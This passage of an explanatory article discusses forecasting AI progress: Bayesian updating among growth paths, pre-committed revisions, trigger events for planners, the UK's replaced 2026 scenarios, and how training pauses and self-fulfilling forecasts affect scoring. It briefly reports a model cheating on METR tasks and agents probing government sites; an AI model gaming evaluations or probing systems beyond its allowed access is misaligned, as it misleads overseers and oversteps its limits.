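| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.607 | 0.303 | 65% |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 0.607 | 0.121 | 26% |

The middle path gained weight even though the result, three doublings, was one doubling above it. The slow path lost most of its weight, and the result didn't favour either of the other two paths because it was equally far from both. The forecaster would switch her baseline to the fast path only if she measured more than about 3.5 doublings.

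Her average forecast for a half-year rises from 2.1 doublings to 2.4. If she had kept only the middle path and multiplied its speed by 3/2, she would now expect three doublings every half-year. That method treats the whole surprise as a lasting change of speed. With Bayes' rule, she attributes part of it to measurement error.

A standard error of one doubling is realistic, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, implies an error of about 0.95 doublings in a single reading. A change between two readings would be even less certain, unless both readings share the same error.

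Measurements of this quality can't quickly separate paths that lie close together. If two paths predict 2 and 2.2 doublings every half-year, a result of 3 changes the odds between them by a factor of only about 1.2. After k half-years, the paths are 0.2k doublings apart. If the forecaster compares only the latest reading with the start, the average log of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true path is then (0.2k)²/2. This reaches ln 10, a tenfold change in the odds, after nearly 11 half-years, assuming that measurement error is the only noise. If real progress also speeds up and slows down at random, that change could take decades.

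Bayes' rule can also make a forecaster too confident when none of her three paths is right. If she measured seven doublings, the fast path would get a weight of 99.9% because the other two fit even worse. Yet if the fast path were right, a result that far above its prediction would happen only about once in 700 tries. She should check the measurement and then look for a path she has left out. Setting aside some weight at the start for "none of these" makes a missing path easier to notice, though she can't calculate a likelihood for a path she hasn't described.

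Kokotajlo's revisions after *AI 2027* seem to shift probability between scenarios more than they change the assumed speed of progress. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later but still gave about a 20% chance to AGI by the end of 2027, so he kept some probability on the original path.

### Deciding on the update in advance

After seeing a result, a forecaster can usually find a reason why it fits what she already believed. Redwood Research tried to prevent this by writing down in advance how it would respond to four ways 2026 could go.

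If AI progressed about as the paper forecasts, its dates would move slightly later and its probability of fully automated AI research before 2029 would fall. If progress were clearly slower than that, the dates would move later still. If progress were faster than the paper forecasts but slower than the path to powerful AI in March 2027, the paper's dates would move earlier, while Anthropic should probably move its own dates later. Both revisions would be sensible because the evidence would fall between the two forecasts.

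The fourth possibility was that AI would keep to the fast path through June 2026. In that case, Redwood Research would raise its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. The odds would rise from 0.064 to 0.176, so Redwood would be treating the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if powerful AI will arrive by then as if it won't.

Stating numbers in advance can also expose inconsistencies. The 6% has to equal the average of the later probabilities, weighted by how likely each version of 2026 is. Suppose the fast path had a 5% chance of lasting through June. It would then contribute 5% × 15%, or 0.75 percentage points. More than five of the six points would have to come from versions in which powerful AI arrives after a slower start. That is consistent with the article's view that such an early arrival would probably need an algorithmic breakthrough, but a reader could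 easily have assumed that most of the 6% came from the fast path.

### Triggers for replacing a baseline

Planners can't recalculate probabilities after every new AI model, so Sarma and colleagues recommend naming events that would force a reassessment. Their two examples are AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either event would require planners to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is far away.

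Both triggers must be defined more precisely before anyone could use them. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at a day and a half, almost two weeks or more than six weeks of work, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The software trigger also needs a success rate.

The research trigger depends on data that AI companies hold. Sarma and colleagues note that most public evidence comes from researchers at those companies, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. They also warn that more automation does not necessarily mean faster progress, because companies may need it just to maintain the current pace. A planner should therefore measure acceleration separately rather than treat the 50% mark as proof of it.

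A trigger can also go off by accident. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 80 hours, the true horizon is 50 hours, and each measurement has a standard error of one doubling. A single test then has about a 25% chance of exceeding the threshold, and with four independent tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm lowers this to about 23%, but it also makes a real crossing easier to miss. If the true horizon is 160 hours, a single test exceeds the threshold 84% of the time, but two tests in a row both exceed it only 71% of the time.

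The amount of confirmation to wait for depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI has been shown to do before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. They would base help for displaced workers on observed changes in jobs and wages, although governments need to build the programmes before those changes appear. They also argue that an annual review would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a planner who checks it once a year could be using a figure that is too low by a factor of eight.

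### How the UK replaced its 2023 scenarios

The British baseline was a set of scenarios with no probabilities to update, and the Government Office for Science revised it by replacing the scenarios in June 2026. The office had drawn up the first set in 2023 and published it in 2025. As reasons for the change, it cited much more capable AI, faster investment and adoption, and a changed geopolitical situation. For example, ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that cost a fraction as much to train as Western systems.

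The office kept the target year but rewrote all the evidence behind its uncertainties. It also moved limits on inputs such as data and computing power from the uncertainty about access to the one about capability. An annex compares each new scenario with its closest predecessor and explains these changes to the scores, which run from 1 to 5:

| New scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Changes in score |
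|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | None (replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI) | New scenario |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |

The annex cites no particular event since 2023 to justify any of these six changes. Adoption rises in Transformation Economy because AI could hardly displace so many workers unless most firms used it. Safety falls in Take-Off mainly because the scenario absorbed a second scenario, about AI that people can't control. Such changes make the scenarios more coherent, but they aren't evidence about AI. The annex also lists Slow Burn's access score as 2, while the scenario itself lists it as 3.

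The scores aren't comparable across the two sets because the office defines them relative to the present. A department that used the AI Wild West scenario in 2025 to represent continued progress would now find that scenario's successor listed as a slowdown. To see how the range of futures has changed, readers have to compare the descriptions.

### When a forecast's conditions fail

If a forecast's condition isn't met, later events may not show whether the forecast was right. The dates in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The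 Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that OpenAI went further in September and paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards.

A short pause makes little difference to a forecast measured in years. If the time horizon doubles every four months and all progress stops for two weeks, the horizon ends up about 8% lower than it would have been, a difference too small for METR to detect. A six-month halt would lower it by about 65%. The pauses of 2026 covered only some companies and some kinds of work, so they probably slowed overall progress less than their length suggests. An open-ended pause is harder to forecast around because nobody knows when it will end.

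A forecaster can account for interruptions in AI development by publishing two forecasts, one for progress if development continues at full speed and one for the chance and length of interruptions. If a pause then delays a milestone by six months, she can subtract those months before scoring the first forecast, and score the second against the pause itself. Subtracting the full six months is only a rough correction, because researchers may keep improving algorithms while large training runs are on hold. She should also decide beforehand what counts as a pause, or she could excuse any late milestone by finding a company that slowed down.

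Whether an event departs from the baseline also depends on which quantity the forecaster predicts. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The best publicly available model would then fall behind its baseline, but the best model in existence might not, since OpenAI had already built the system. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether that second baseline still held.

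### Forecasts that change what they predict

People's responses to a forecast can make it more or less accurate. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies planned their research around it. Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. The trend therefore held partly because companies worked to meet it.

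AI forecasts could help bring about the rapid progress they predict if investors pay for data centres because they expect it. They could also lead people to slow that progress. Lifland told AXRP that the attention *AI 2027* received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that it persuaded many people that AI could advance quickly. If governments slow AI down in response to such warnings, the scenario will look less accurate partly because people took it seriously. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

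A simple equation shows what a forecaster can do about it. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 50% if nobody predicts one, and each percentage point in a published forecast p makes people careful enough to lower it by 0.4 points:

real chance = 0.5 − 0.4p

If she publishes 50%, the real chance falls to 30%, so she looks too pessimistic. If she then publishes 30%, it rises to 38%. Only a forecast of about 36% matches the chance it produces. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, as long as people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. But she has to know how people will respond to find it. It also may not be the most useful number to publish, because a forecast of 50% would prevent more accidents.

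Errors can be harder to see when people respond to a forecast by working towards it. If the real chance of an event were 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the forecast probability, a forecast of 30% would produce a real chance of 34% and a forecast of 70% would produce 66%. Both forecasts would look well calibrated, although they lead to very different outcomes.

Developers may also train models to do well on the measure forecasters use. Redwood Research considers the argument that companies haven't yet optimised for time horizon and could lengthen it quickly by training models on longer tasks. If they did so because METR's chart attracts attention, the charted trend could continue while AI improved less at other work. A forecaster who relied on that measure alone would see no reason to revise her baseline.
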